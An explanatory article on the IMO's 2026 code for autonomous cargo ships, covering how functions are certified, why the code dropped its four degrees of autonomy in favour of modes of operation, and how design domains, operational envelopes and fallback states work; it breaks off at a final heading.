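# What the international code for autonomous merchant ships teaches about certifying levels of autonomy

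## What is the international code for autonomous ships, and how are ships certified?

The International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships, or MASS Code, is the first worldwide safety code for cargo ships that software or people ashore can operate. A maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is a ship that can, to a varying degree, operate independently of human interaction. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that sets rules for international shipping, adopted the Code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July 2026. The Code is voluntary for now, but IMO plans a binding version for the 2030s. It has 24 chapters (IMO, 2026). A national authority certifies particular functions of a ship, such as navigation or mooring, within limits that it agrees on in advance with the ship's owner.

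### What a certificate is, and who signs it

A certificate is a statement by a named authority that a named thing meets a named standard, under stated conditions and for a stated time. The model MASS Safety Certificate in the Code's appendix has a place for each of these. It names the State and the person or organisation that signs on its behalf, then gives the ship's name, port of registry, gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) and IMO identification number. The standard is the Code, cited by resolution number. Most of the conditions are in an attached record, including a description of how the ship is meant to work and a summary of which tasks fall to people and which to machines. The certificate remains valid until its expiry date only if the ship passes annual and intermediate surveys, which are inspections with tests.

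Under paragraph 5.6.1, a certificate lapses early in three cases: the ship misses a survey, nobody endorses the certificate after a survey, or the ship moves to another country's register. A move ends the certificate even if the ship itself hasn't changed, because the authority that vouched for the ship is no longer responsible for it. The new authority must satisfy itself that the ship qualifies before it issues a new certificate.

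That authority is the flag State (called "the Administration" in the Code), the country whose register the ship is on. IMO writes the standard but does not sign ships' certificates. The flag State can do the work with its own officials or, under paragraph 5.1.2, pass it to an organisation that it recognises. This is usually a classification society, a private body that sets technical rules for ships and often surveys and certifies them for flag States. The flag State remains responsible for the ship even if a private company inspects it.

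A MASS carries its new certificate in addition to the ordinary ones, which are based on older treaties. The main treaty is the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), which covers matters such as construction, fire protection and navigation equipment. The 1972 collision regulations (COLREG) set the traffic rules at sea, including which ship gives way. A third treaty, STCW, governs the training, certification and watchkeeping of seafarers.

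According to the Code's preamble, IMO's existing instruments were written on the assumption that a ship has at least a minimum crew on board. The Code fills the gaps left by that assumption and otherwise keeps the older rules in place. An autonomous ship must still obey COLREG, and under paragraph 8.1.1 it has no privilege over conventional ships. If a ship meets a SOLAS requirement through the Code rather than in the usual way, paragraph 5.1.6 calls for the flag State to record the exemption or equivalent arrangement on the SOLAS certificate too, where any inspector can find it.

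### Rules that set a goal

Ship safety rules can be prescriptive, specifying a solution such as a ladder's width and spacing, or goal-based, specifying a result and leaving the solution open. For example, one of IMO's goal-based standards for large oil tankers and bulk carriers requires "adequate means of access" to the ship's internal structures, so that inspectors can get close enough to examine the steel and measure its thickness. IMO explains that classification societies or national authorities then write specific rules that a shipyard can follow, and independent auditors check whether those rules would achieve the goal. IMO dates the shift towards goal-based rules to the 1990s, when its Maritime Safety Committee, the organisation's senior technical body, concluded that prescriptive regulations could not cope with new ship designs.

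The audits do find faults, and goal-based regulation, done properly, involves arguing over them in detail. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, auditors found ten failures to conform in the rules of Biro Klasifikasi Indonesia, the Indonesian classification society. In May 2026 the committee accepted that the society had corrected all ten. One delegation was unconvinced about one of them, because the society still seemed to be using a newer version of the standard wave data without having documented what difference that made.

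The MASS Code combines the two styles. Part II holds principles that apply to every MASS, on matters such as surveys, risk assessment, software and manning. Part III is organized by function. Each chapter sets a goal and divides it into functional requirements, many of which come with more concrete "expected performances". For example, the goal of the navigation chapter is safe navigation. One functional requirement, in section 16.5, is that a person must be able to override the navigation system from any place that can control navigation. The expected performance under it is that the override should be simple to operate, independent of the system it overrides, and immediate. A ship satisfies a functional requirement by meeting all the expected performances under it, or by showing that some of its arrangements already comply with existing IMO rules and that the rest meet the expected performances.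 With the flag State's agreement, a ship can skip chapters of part III that have no bearing on its functions, but it cannot skip any of part II.

IMO describes parts I and II as prescriptive and part III as goal-based, which is only roughly right. Part II's provision that a ship should have only one responsible master at a time is strictly prescriptive, but much of part II is not. Paragraph 9.1, for example, calls for designs that minimise the threat to life, other ships and the sea, which is too general for a shipyard to build from. Regulators rarely use either approach in a pure form, according to *Goals-based and rules-based approaches to regulation*, a survey published by the British government.

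This openness means that two flag States could accept quite different margins for the same manoeuvre. The navigation chapter calls for "timely" decisions to change course or speed and "adequate" situational awareness, but gives no figure in metres or seconds for either. Under paragraph 6.2, the applicant and the flag State agree the criteria for evaluating the ship between themselves, with the safety of a conventional ship as the benchmark. IMO's auditors check the detailed rules for tankers and bulk carriers, but the Code sets up no equivalent check for autonomous systems. A basic IMO principle for goal-based standards is that they be specific enough not to be open to differing interpretations, and "timely" does not seem to meet it. The binding version may be more specific, once flag States have some cases to compare.

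### From a scoping exercise to a code

IMO put autonomous ships on its agenda in 2017. In May 2018, the Maritime Safety Committee endorsed a first framework for a regulatory scoping exercise (IMO, 2018). *The IMO MASS Regulatory Scoping Exercise* dates the agreed framework to December of that year, which is why sources give different starting dates. The exercise reviewed the safety treaties provision by provision to identify which provisions would prevent autonomous ships from operating, which would apply without trouble, which needed amending or clarifying, and which were irrelevant. For this purpose, the committee sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy, a scale that does not appear in the Code.

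The exercise ended in May 2021. The most pressing problems listed by IMO (2021) included the meaning of "master", "crew" and "responsible person", especially on ships under remote control or full autonomy. The committee preferred to address the gaps together in a single goal-based instrument.

Writing the Code took another five years. In June 2023, MarineLink's *IMO Agrees on Relevance of STCW to Autonomous Shipping* reported that IMO expected to adopt it by 2025. The committee later moved the date to May 2026, according to MarineLink's *MSC 109 Advances Autonomous Ship Code*, and adopted the Code that month. The Code is resolution MSC.595(111), where 111 is the number of the committee's session.

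Because the Code is voluntary, its provisions use "should" where a treaty would use "shall", and the resolution only "invites" governments to put it into effect. *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* points out that the legal weight of such a text depends on what flag States do with it. If they build it into their approvals, it may come to define reasonable conduct well before it binds anyone. The Code does not create rules on liability. A flag State's certificate also does not guarantee a ship entry to every other country's waters. During the May session, one State reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into waters under its jurisdiction.

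The binding version of the Code is to take effect through a new chapter of SOLAS. IMO's announcement of the Code (IMO, 2026) set out a plan for development in 2028, adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. IMO's newsroom (IMO, 2026) described a voluntary period of at least two years, but the published dates make it five and a half. In May, several delegations called the timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group that drafted the Code acknowledged that 2032 was ambitious, kept 2030 as the target for adoption, and said it might have to reconsider the date.

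The doubters have a reasonable case, because the voluntary text was late and a binding one is harder to agree. IMO has assigned six sub-committees to help revise the code, but by the end of the May session nobody had drafted the requests telling them what to look at. The working group also ran out of time to discuss the experience-building phase, which is supposed to collect data from autonomous ships in service to inform the binding version.

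All this passed to the committee's 112th session, which has yet to take place as of early December 2026. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), a letter of 20 July from the Secretary-General, invites governments to meet from 14 to 18 December. The session's draft tasks include a framework for the experience-building phase, a reporting template and the overdue requests to the sub-committees. In *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026), the U.S. Coast Guard anticipates that the framework will be finished there. The classification society DNV notes in *IMO MSC 111* (2026) that IMO can adopt the binding Code before the experience-building phase is complete. That makes the 2030 date easier to meet, but the rules could become binding while the evidence for them is still coming in. At least one delegation argued in May that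 the date should not take precedence over the quality of the rules.

### Which ships count

Chapter 2 limits the Code to cargo ships that fall under chapter I of SOLAS and the remote operations centres that serve them. A remote operations centre is a place away from the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, the ships covered are in practice cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, although IMO's resolution invites governments to apply the Code to smaller ones as far as practicable. The Code does not cover passenger ships, high-speed cargo craft, warships, or government ships on non-commercial service.

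Within that class, a ship qualifies as a MASS if autonomous or remotely operated technology augments or replaces functions that the crew on board would otherwise perform. Many highly automated ships are not MASS, because under paragraph 3 of the preamble, "enhanced automation does not qualify a ship as a MASS".

Taken alone, that test is vague. An ordinary autopilot, which holds a heading that an officer has set, moves the rudder without human intervention and augments something a sailor at the wheel would otherwise do. On the preamble's wording, one could argue that every ship with an autopilot is a MASS, though nobody intends that.

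Paragraph 2.1 is the better filter, because it applies the Code only when the flag State judges that complying with the existing rules is impracticable or insufficient. SOLAS already covers autopilots, so an autopilot alone does not bring a ship under the Code. A system that keeps the lookout and decides when to turn away from another ship can bring a ship under it, because the existing rules assume that an officer does both. Since the flag State makes the decision, a ship could in principle count as a MASS under one flag and as a conventional ship under another.

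The Code can also apply to a ship with a crew, because paragraph 2.3 covers individual autonomous or remotely operated functions even where people on board handle everything else. A fully crewed container ship with one autonomous function can be a MASS for that function, while its officers run the rest of the ship under the ordinary rules.

A similar question has come up for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by using software tools over many steps with limited human direction. Some researchers propose that an independent body certify each agent at a level of autonomy, a single grade for how far it acts without a human. IMO had a four-part scale of this general kind in 2018, but the code it adopted eight years later certifies functions instead.

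## Why does the code not grade ships by degree of autonomy?

IMO's four degrees of autonomy date from 2018, but by mid-2023 its negotiators were using different terms. IMO never announced that it was dropping the degrees, and the published accounts of its working groups give no reason for the change. The papers that governments and industry bodies sent to IMO between those dates include objections to the degrees, most of them good.

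### What the four degrees measured

IMO introduced the four degrees as preliminary definitions for its scoping exercise. Degree one is a "ship with automated processes and decision support". Seafarers on board operate it, and though some operations may run automatically, at times without supervision, the crew is ready to take control. Degree two is a "remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board". People elsewhere operate the ship, but the seafarers can take over. Degree three is a remotely controlled ship with no seafarers on board. Degree four, the "fully autonomous ship", has an operating system that makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

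When the separate ingredients of each degree are laid out, the degrees look less like steps of increasing autonomy than their numbering suggests.

| Degree | Who decides | Where the person in control is | Is anyone on board? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | People, with help from software | On the ship | Yes |
| Two | People | Somewhere else | Yes |
| Three | People | Somewhere else | No |
| Four | Software | Not specified | Not specified |

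The step from degree one to degree two moves the person in control off the ship, and the step from two to three removes the crew. Only the step to degree four transfers the decisions to a machine. The scale therefore ranks a ship that someone ashore steers by hand, which has no autonomy, above a crewed ship whose software does most of the navigating.

Some ships fit two degrees at once. A cargo ship could have software that keeps the lookout and chooses the course in mid-ocean while ten seafarers maintain the engines. It would fit degree one because people on board can take control, and degree four because the software makes the decisions. Ringbom, in *Regulating autonomous ships* (2019), had already separated the level of autonomy from the level of manning and treated them as two separate sliding scales.

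A single degree also has to cover everything the ship does. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023) point out in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS* that fire protection may need to be autonomous for a whole voyage, while navigation may be autonomous only where the anti-collision system can detect trouble early enough. Nor can one degree describe a voyage during which the ship's autonomy changes. An interviewee told Ship Technology that a ship might leave port as a traditional manual ship, switch to remote control, and then run autonomously at night.

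Mixing crew location with control of the ship did limited harm in the scoping exercise. The exercise had to consider crew location, because a treaty rule that assumes an officer on the bridge causes trouble as soon as the officer leaves, whoever or whatever is steering. But crew location is a much worse basis for deciding how to test software.

### How the degrees dropped out

In February 2021, three months before the exercise ended, the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) asked IMO to re-evaluate the degrees. Its *Comments on documents MSC 102/5/1* and others (2021) noted that the governments reviewing the treaties had each developed their own assumptions and interpretations. IACS recommended setting requirements for each function in which an autonomous system replaces a human, or a remote operator replaces a person on board. It cited two earlier submissions to IMO,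 one calling for the degrees to be re-evaluated and the other proposing a focus on autonomous functions and tasks.

IMO did not take the advice at once, and when the exercise ended it still envisaged a code "suitable for all four degrees of autonomy". In a paper for IMO's October session, Japan and Russia proposed drafting a goal-based code while revising the degrees in parallel, "as necessary". According to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Slow steaming to a mandatory international MASS Code*, the correspondence group, which works on drafts between sessions, was then to consider, if time allowed, whether to amend the degrees.

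A joint working group of three IMO committees agreed in April 2023 that every MASS should have a responsible human master, "regardless of mode of operation or degree or level of autonomy", according to *Updates on the developments of the IMO MASS Code* (Faivre, 2026), a presentation by a specialist at the classification society Bureau Veritas. Two months later, the Maritime Safety Committee's own working group adopted "modes of operation" as a working term. It also agreed on the terms "operational envelope", meaning the ship's capabilities and limits, and "concept of operations", meaning a document that describes the proposed system. By February 2024, when IACS commented on the draft Code in *Definitions of terminology of MASS and autonomous systems* (2024), the principle about the master ended at "regardless of mode of operation" and no longer mentioned degree or level of autonomy.

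That deletion is as close as these documents come to recording the change. Faivre summarises the June 2023 report point by point, and IACS's position paper *MASS (Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships)* (2026) lists the negotiations session by session, but neither records a decision to abandon the degrees or a reason for doing so. The drafters may never have made such a decision. Amending the degrees was an optional item, and they may have stopped needing the old scale once they had a term that applied to functions. The nearest thing to an explanation in the Code is paragraph 1.2.3, where IMO lists among its drafting principles that the text be "goal-based and addressing matters at the functional level".

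### What the Code uses instead

Paragraph 4.19 of the Code still describes a MASS as able to operate independently "to a varying degree", but the Code never assigns a number to that degree. It uses three other definitions instead.

Paragraph 4.7 defines a control action as "the acquisition of information, analysis of information, decision-making, or implementation of actions". Paragraph 4.2 applies "autonomous" to processes or equipment "designed and verified to, under specified conditions, determine control action(s) without human intervention". Paragraph 4.22 defines modes of operation as the conditions under which a ship's functions run, "i.e. autonomous or remotely-operated, with or without persons on board".

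Control can be remote or autonomous, and people can be on board or not, which makes four modes. These roughly match the old degrees. Remote operation with people on board corresponds to degree two, and remote operation without them to degree three. Degree four splits into autonomous operation with and without people on board. Degree one mostly disappears, because a ship that only has enhanced automation does not count as a MASS.

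IMO kept much of the content of its scale of degrees but applied it to a ship's functions instead of the whole ship. Each function runs in a mode, which the crew can switch during a voyage. The modes are not ranked, so nobody has to decide whether an autonomous ship with a crew ranks above a remotely operated ship without one.

The definition of a control action joins its four parts with "or". IACS wanted "and", arguing that a control action consists of all four parts, and proposed defining autonomy as the ability to do all four independently of human control. IMO kept "or", so each part is a control action in its own right. Read literally, this makes software autonomous if it decides for itself which radar echoes to analyse, even when an officer makes every steering decision. That fits badly with the exclusion of enhanced automation, and a flag State will have to use some judgement. The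 advantage of "or" is that an inspector can consider each part separately, which helps when, as is quite common, software handles three parts and a person handles the fourth.

### Ten levels, four stages or a yes-or-no question

The practice of grading automation by number goes back to Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who listed ten levels in 1978 while studying remotely operated undersea vehicles. At level one, the human does everything. At levels two to four, the computer offers a set of options, then narrows them down, then recommends one. At level five it carries out its recommendation if the human approves, and at level six it goes ahead unless the human vetoes it in time. From level seven up, it acts without waiting for the human, and the levels differ in how much it reports afterwards. At level ten it ignores the human altogether.

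Rødseth and Wennersberg argue that this list describes stages in making a decision, with the human effectively in control up to level six and the machine from level seven. Sheridan also had doubts about how people used the list, remarking in 2000 that the published levels had been "taken more seriously than were expected". The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman quotes this remark in a 2020 essay hosted by STS Roundtable.

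In the same year, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the single list into four scales, one for each kind of work that a machine can take over: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Each scale runs from fully manual to fully automatic, so a system gets four ratings instead of one. Under this model, a designer chooses each level mainly by its effect on human performance, since automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

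The Code's definition of a control action has almost exactly these four parts, in the same order. IACS's comments on the draft give sources for many definitions but not for this one, so the Code may have borrowed the parts indirectly, through other sources. IACS had also asked IMO in 2021 to start from how people and devices share four phases of a task, which it called situational awareness, analysis of alternatives, decision making and action implementation. The Code has the four stages of the 2000 model but not its levels.

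Collision avoidance shows why it helps to score the stages separately. On many ships, radar gathers the positions of other vessels, a computer works out which of them will pass too close, an officer chooses the turn, and the autopilot carries it out. In the 2000 model, that system scores high on acquisition, analysis and implementation and low on decision. If the owner installs software that chooses the turn, only the decision score rises. Regulators care most about this change, but an average of the four scores would barely change.

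Rødseth and Wennersberg reject levels more thoroughly. In their view, autonomy is either present or absent, and an ordinary autopilot is autonomous only while a person can safely stop watching it. On open water, it is autonomous if the operator knows that no collision is possible for long enough ahead. Among obstacles, it is merely automatic, because somebody has to keep judging whether it is safe to carry on. If it is connected to a radar that warns the operator early enough, it is autonomous again until the warning sounds. The autopilot does the same job in all three cases.

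Their test compares how far ahead the system can reliably predict that it will not need help with how long a person needs to understand the situation and take control. If the first time is longer, the function is autonomous. They think an operator in a remote centre would very likely need less than a minute, while a crew asleep at night with no backup ashore might need 20 minutes. The crew's location matters only through its effect on response time, and they leave it out of the definition of autonomy.

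This has had some influence on the Code. Rødseth and Wennersberg had argued for such a definition in earlier papers, and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) included a version of it in the vocabulary for autonomous ships it published in 2022. IACS identified that vocabulary as the source of the Code's draft definition of "autonomous". The adopted wording differs, but it still requires that somebody has designed and verified the system for specified conditions, and it does not allow for a system to be half-autonomous.

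Their position is less absolute than it sounds. From the same two times, they derive a set of cooperation modes: exclusive control by the operator, control by the operator with help from automation, and automation in control within limits. They add full autonomy for completeness, though they think it unlikely for ships. In that order, the modes form a scale from no guaranteed warning to no need for a warning. This scale is better than IMO's degrees because it measures one quantity and an engineer could test a ship against it.

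Treating autonomy as a yes-or-no property has also drawn a legal objection. Working from a late draft, Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, finds a contradiction between functions that run without human intervention and the Code's demand for human oversight and control, which may make a completely autonomous function impossible in practice. Judging by paragraph 4.2 alone, the contradiction seems smaller, since software can determine a control action while a person watches and can override it. But Friedman is right that the word "autonomous" leaves open how closely anyone is watching. Rødseth and Wennersberg would reserve the word for functions that need no attention from the operator until an alert, and paragraph 4.2 does not go that far.

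The draft of the Code that IACS reviewed in 2024 had finer terms for the human's role. It distinguished strategic control, in which an operator issues instructions to a whole fleet, from tactical control, such as changing the minimum distance at which the ship may pass others and letting it work out the manoeuvre. IACS proposed deleting both terms because the Code did not use them, and they do not appear among the adopted definitions. "Remotely-operated" therefore covers both a person steering with a joystick and one who adjusts a setting every few hours. These jobs differ greatly in workload and in the effect of a lost connection, but a regulator cannot tell them apart from the mode of operation alone.

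### The case for levels

In *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, an article for the industry association Shipping Australia, Shahbakhsh (2026) argues that the people who deal with a ship need to know things that a degree cannot convey, such as who has authority during the approach to a port and what happens if the link to shore fails. The four degrees are easy to remember and explain, and Shahbakhsh concedes that the scale was familiar, simple and useful for starting a difficult conversation.

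People still use the degrees. In May 2026 the ship insurer West P&I's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* used them to explain the subject. After IMO adopted the Code, the shipping news site gCaptain wrongly reported that it "covers four degrees of autonomy". If specialist journalists make that mistake, customers and port officials probably will too. This would matter if they assumed that somebody had certified a ship at a particular degree.

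Levels also allow closer scrutiny of more autonomous ships. Rødseth and Wennersberg acknowledge that DNV and Lloyd's Register, another classification society, use levels to set requirements for systems as automation increases. Lloyd's Register proposed seven levels in 2017, from AL0 to AL6. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president at the classification society ABS, wants owners to begin with decision support and add autonomy in controlled phases, with testing and validation at each one. Published levels would give a flag State a minimum to insist on at each level. Under the Code, the flag State has to work out with the applicant how much evidence is enough, and a small registry with few specialists may not be in a strong position to do that. Proposals to certify AI agents by level have much the same appeal.

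The argument's weakness is that danger does not always rise with autonomy. An uncrewed barge crossing an empty fjord by itself may threaten far fewer people than a tanker whose tired officers rely on decision support in a crowded strait. Kei agrees that higher levels are not always better and that the right level depends on the operation, the risk and the human involvement required. An older scheme, ALFUS, tried to account for this by scoring the difficulty of the environment and the mission as well as the degree of automation, but using three scores loses most of the simplicity that made levels attractive.

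The best-known scale is the car industry's, in which the engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises. At level 3 the system drives but can prompt the human to take over, and at level 4 it handles its own failures within the conditions it was designed for. Level 5 has no such limits. Shneiderman objects that such one-dimensional scales represent only situations in which more automation means less human control. A phone camera is a counterexample, because it focuses by itself while the photographer chooses the picture.

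SAE's levels apply to a driving feature while it is in use, so one car can have features at several levels. This avoids the problem of labelling a whole vehicle. SAE treats the conditions in which a feature works as a separate matter. Each level also depends on fairly definite facts about who steers, who watches the road and who deals with a failure, which makes the levels clearer than IMO's degrees. Shneiderman's objection still applies, because a single number cannot show a design that increases automation and human control together.

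### How DNV grades functions

DNV, a classification society, has tried to keep levels of autonomy without giving each ship a single overall grade. Offshore Energy reports that DNV launched its Autonomous and Remotely Operated Ships (AROS) class notations in December 2024 and made them available from 1 January 2025. A class notation shows that a ship meets a particular set of the society's rules. Vogler, Sames and colleagues, of DNV, explain that earlier projects were assessed case by case, which led to inconsistent ideas of what safety required and a good deal of extra engineering.

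DNV's notations cover four functions: navigation, engineering, operational and safety. For each function, DNV records a category (remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy or full autonomy) and a location of control (on board, off the ship or a hybrid of the two). It gives the ship no overall grade. A ship could have supervised autonomy in its engine room with control from shore, and decision support on a bridge where officers still steer.

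With four categories and three locations, each function has twelve possible marks in theory, so there are 20,736 possible combinations for a ship with all four functions marked. Many would make no sense in practice, but the number gives an idea of how much a single grade from one to four leaves out.

The scheme still partly confuses the location of control with autonomy. DNV's *Ensuring the safety of autonomous shipping* names three dimensions: location of control, human involvement and system independence. Yet the categories include "remote control" alongside "full autonomy". "Remote control" mainly describes where the person is, since remote control from on board is hard to picture, and the location mark already records that. A cleaner list would grade only how much the system does by itself.

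DNV presented its definitions as consistent with IMO's plans for the Code, and they are compatible with the adopted text. A ship could carry graded notations from DNV alongside an ungraded MASS certificate, since both deal with functions. Some flag States may use classification societies' grades to decide how much testing to require. Levels would then return through private rules, even though IMO left them out of the Code.

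## What does an autonomous ship's certificate say?

The MASS Safety Certificate is a short form that does not grade the ship. Most of it would be the same for an uncrewed ship that software steers across the North Sea as for a crewed ship that can moor itself. The details that distinguish them are in a longer attached document, the MASS Record, which sets out what software and people ashore may do on that ship, on which parts of a voyage, and within what limits.

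### The certificate and its Record

The flag State official who signs the certificate attests that surveyors tested the ship's autonomous and remote functions with satisfactory results. The official also ticks a box for each chapter of part III that the ship complied with. The nine boxes cover subjects including navigation, connectivity, fire protection, cargo and mooring.

A tick gives very little information about how a ship operates. The navigation chapter alone covers four sub-functions, listed in section 16.4: voyage planning, situational awareness, avoiding collisions and groundings, and carrying out the planned route. Any of these can be autonomous or remotely operated while a crew handles the rest, so a ship whose software only plans voyages can have the same tick as one whose software decides when to turn to avoid a collision.

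A port official who saw only the certificate could easily misjudge the ship, so IMO says the Record should stay permanently attached to the certificate. The certificate also has a space for the Record's document number, version and date, so that its general statement of safety applies to one definite set of limits.

Most of the Record describes the ship's concept of operations. The Code defines this document loosely, but annex 2 outlines it more fully. In it, the applicant describes the ship's purpose and equipment, the functions that software or people ashore will perform, the limits on those functions, the people involved, and any rules the ship cannot follow as written. Under paragraph 6.1.3, every later step of the approval process starts from this document.

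DNV used a similar format in a study for the EU's European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA). One case was a fleet of three identical uncrewed cargo ships on short routes. DNV described the ships' mission, operating area and weather limits, then their layout, control centre and communication link, and then their autonomous systems and how these fit together.

The Record also lists the ship's key systems and gives each one an identifier. An inspector can use the identifier to trace the collision-avoidance software, for instance, from that list to its survey requirements. The task allocation summary, which sets out the tasks for people and machines, covers normal, abnormal and emergency situations. Annex 1 calls for enough detail to evaluate the human operators' workload.

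Another part of the certificate lists the deviations from other rules that the flag State has authorised, with the alternative arrangement for each. *Study of the risks and regulatory issues of specific cases of MASS* (Øie, 2020), a summary of work that DNV, then called DNV GL, did for EMSA, identified the rules most likely to cause trouble for a ship whose bridge is empty for long periods: the SOLAS rule on manning, the STCW rules on watchkeeping, and the COLREG rules on responsibility and lookout. A flag State could plausibly list the watchkeeping rules as a deviation, with a watch from shore as the alternative. COLREG is harder to treat this way, because section 16.2 of the Code calls for compliance with it.

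The Record ends with a list of the remote operations centres that may work with the ship, each of which needs its own certificate. Each centre's entry gives its location, the company that runs it, the scope of its work, its back-up arrangements and the conditions for transferring control. Any change to the list requires another survey of the ship.

How much a reader can learn from a Record will depend on the people who fill it in. IMO offers the forms as guidance and lets a flag State omit elements that a particular ship does not need. In the cell for a limitation, they can enter a precise figure or a vague phrase, and a vague phrase would be little more useful than a tick.

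### Who does what, and where

The most informative page of the Record is a table of modes of operation. It has a block for each phase of the voyage. A new phase usually begins when the ship's surroundings change or an operation starts or ends. Each block has a row for each function, showing the mode, who or what performs the function and where, and who or what supervises it and where.

The form has room for three modes for each function in each phase, because a ship may need more than one. For example, software might avoid other ships in light traffic and hand over to a person ashore when traffic builds up. The concept of operations should give the criteria and procedures for switching between modes.

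MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) reports that four companies have agreed to study an ore carrier of about 325,000 tonnes whose bridge would be empty only under specific low-risk conditions, such as open-ocean passage. A table with a block for each phase can describe such a ship.

In an invented example, a 120-metre container ship runs between two ports on the same coast. It leaves the first port with a master and two sailors on board. A remote operator steers while the master stands ready on the bridge to take over. Once the ship is clear of the harbour, a boat takes all three people off and a master ashore assumes command. The ship's own software then controls it across open water. At the second port, a remote operator steers it to a berth where automatic equipment moors it. The table might look like this for two functions, collision avoidance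 and mooring.

| Phase | Function | Mode | Performed by, and where | Supervised by, and where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving port | Collision avoidance | Remote, people on board | Remote operator, shore centre | Master, on the bridge |
| Leaving port | Mooring (casting off) | By hand | Two sailors, on deck | Master, on the bridge |
| Open sea | Collision avoidance, light traffic | Autonomous, nobody on board | Navigation software, on the ship | Remote operator, shore centre |
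| Open sea | Collision avoidance, heavier traffic | Remote, nobody on board | Remote operator, shore centre | Master, shore centre |
| Open sea | Mooring | Not in use | – | – |
| Berthing | Collision avoidance | Remote, nobody on board | Remote operator, shore centre | Master, shore centre |
| Berthing | Mooring | Autonomous, nobody on board | Mooring software, on the ship | Remote operator, shore centre |

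A certificate seems more useful if it lists casting off as done "by hand", even though that is not one of the Code's modes. A flag State might leave the row out for that reason and treat casting off as ordinary seamanship, but a reader would then have to guess whether sailors did the job or nobody had considered it.

The last column is less informative than it looks. "Remote operator, shore centre" could mean someone who watches this ship continuously or someone who is responsible for several ships and checks on this one when an alarm sounds. The Code also defines an agent as a human or software that performs or supervises control actions, so the supervisor listed in a cell may be a program. A human master remains responsible in every case, but the table has no column for the master. Readers have to find the missing details in the task allocation summary and the manning documents.

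### From design domain to unsafe state

The table shows who is in control, but the ship also needs to stop relying on a control arrangement when conditions get too bad for it. The Code has a sequence of terms for this, from the limits of one piece of equipment to a ship in danger.

The operational design domain is the range of conditions in which a single system can operate as intended. It includes external conditions such as wind, wave height and location, and internal ones such as component failure. Under paragraph 8.3.2.2, a system should be able to detect whether it is within its domain.

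The operational envelope sets the limits for the whole ship. Paragraph 8.3.1.1 extends it to "all reasonably foreseeable degraded states", so the owner cannot base it only on a ship in full working order. Annex 2 suggests limits on visibility, water depth, current, network coverage and traffic, including a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles. IMO wrote that maximum as "X" and left the number to the applicant and the flag State.

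For the invented ship, the limits in the Record might be these.

| Category | Limit |
|---|---|
| Environmental | Wind up to 20 metres per second at sea and 12 when berthing; waves up to 4 metres |
| Geographical | A fixed corridor between the two ports, with coverage from two independent communication links |
| Operational, autonomous mode | No more than six other ships within six nautical miles; top speed of 14 knots |
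| Operational, cameras unavailable | Top speed of 8 knots, with both radars working |

Suppose fog comes down in open water. The ship's cameras can no longer identify other vessels, so they are outside their design domain. Both radars still work, and the software slows the ship to 8 knots, as the last row of the limits allows. The ship is now in what the Code calls a degraded state, but it is still within its envelope and can continue its voyage.

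Under paragraph 8.3.3, a system that leaves its domain does not necessarily take the ship out of its envelope, because another system may be able to do the same job. If the ship needs both its engine and its steering, it has to stay inside the domains of both. If it can keep a safe lookout with either cameras or radars, it only has to stay inside one of those two domains, perhaps at a lower speed. If the envelope were just the overlap of every system's domain, it would be far too small, and the ship would have to abandon its voyage whenever a single sensor left its domain.

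The risk is that several small problems add up. Øie gives the example of a damaged cargo hatch on a ship that has also chosen a poor route. Neither seems critical alone, but together they can be fatal once a storm sends heavy seas over the deck. Øie recommends a master system that tracks the ship's overall condition and decides when the combined problems are too serious. This finding is based on expert workshops and diagrams of how accidents could develop, not on accident statistics, but it identifies a gap in a rule that applies to systems one at a time. Paragraph 7.9 partly fills the gap with a provision for protection against foreseeable events that affect more than one system.

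If one of the radars now fails in the fog, the ship is outside its envelope. It should enter a fallback state, which the Code defines as a predefined state for a ship that cannot stay within its envelope. If that doesn't work, the company activates a contingency plan, which is a prepared response to an emergency. A ship that is outside its envelope and has not reached a fallback state is in an unsafe state if degraded performance is the cause. Paragraph 13.4.1 includes an alert for a ship that cannot enter a fallback state when it needs to.

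IMO does not use these terms entirely consistently. Paragraph 9.6.2 describes a fallback state as continued operation "at a reduced performance level", which sounds more like the ship doing 8 knots in fog. Paragraph 4.9 treats a degraded state as a deviation from normal operation, but paragraph 4.24 defines normal operation as anything within the envelope. An owner and a surveyor could disagree about whether a ship had merely slowed down or entered a fallback state. The difference matters because a fallback state triggers an alert and a prepared procedure for getting out of it.

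The whole sequence depends on knowing when the ship has crossed the boundary of its design domain. In *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice* (IMarEST, 2026), Liam Talbot, co-chair of the marine engineering institute's autonomous ship group, argues that almost every other requirement in the Code depends on this domain. He asks what sets the boundary and how a ship can detect that it is approaching it. DNV GL had listed badly defined boundaries among the risks of autonomous ships, because an alarm with the wrong threshold sounds too late or not at all.

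Unfamiliarity is much harder to measure than wind speed. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) explains that when software learns from examples, the region in which it is competent is implicit in its training data, so nobody can simply write the boundary down. A camera system may perform well in clear weather and still fail to interpret a flag that warns of divers in the water, and every figure in the Record could be within its limits when that happens. The Code calls for such a system to detect that it has left its domain, but an engineer can only build that check if there is some sign to look for.

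### What a ship can fall back to

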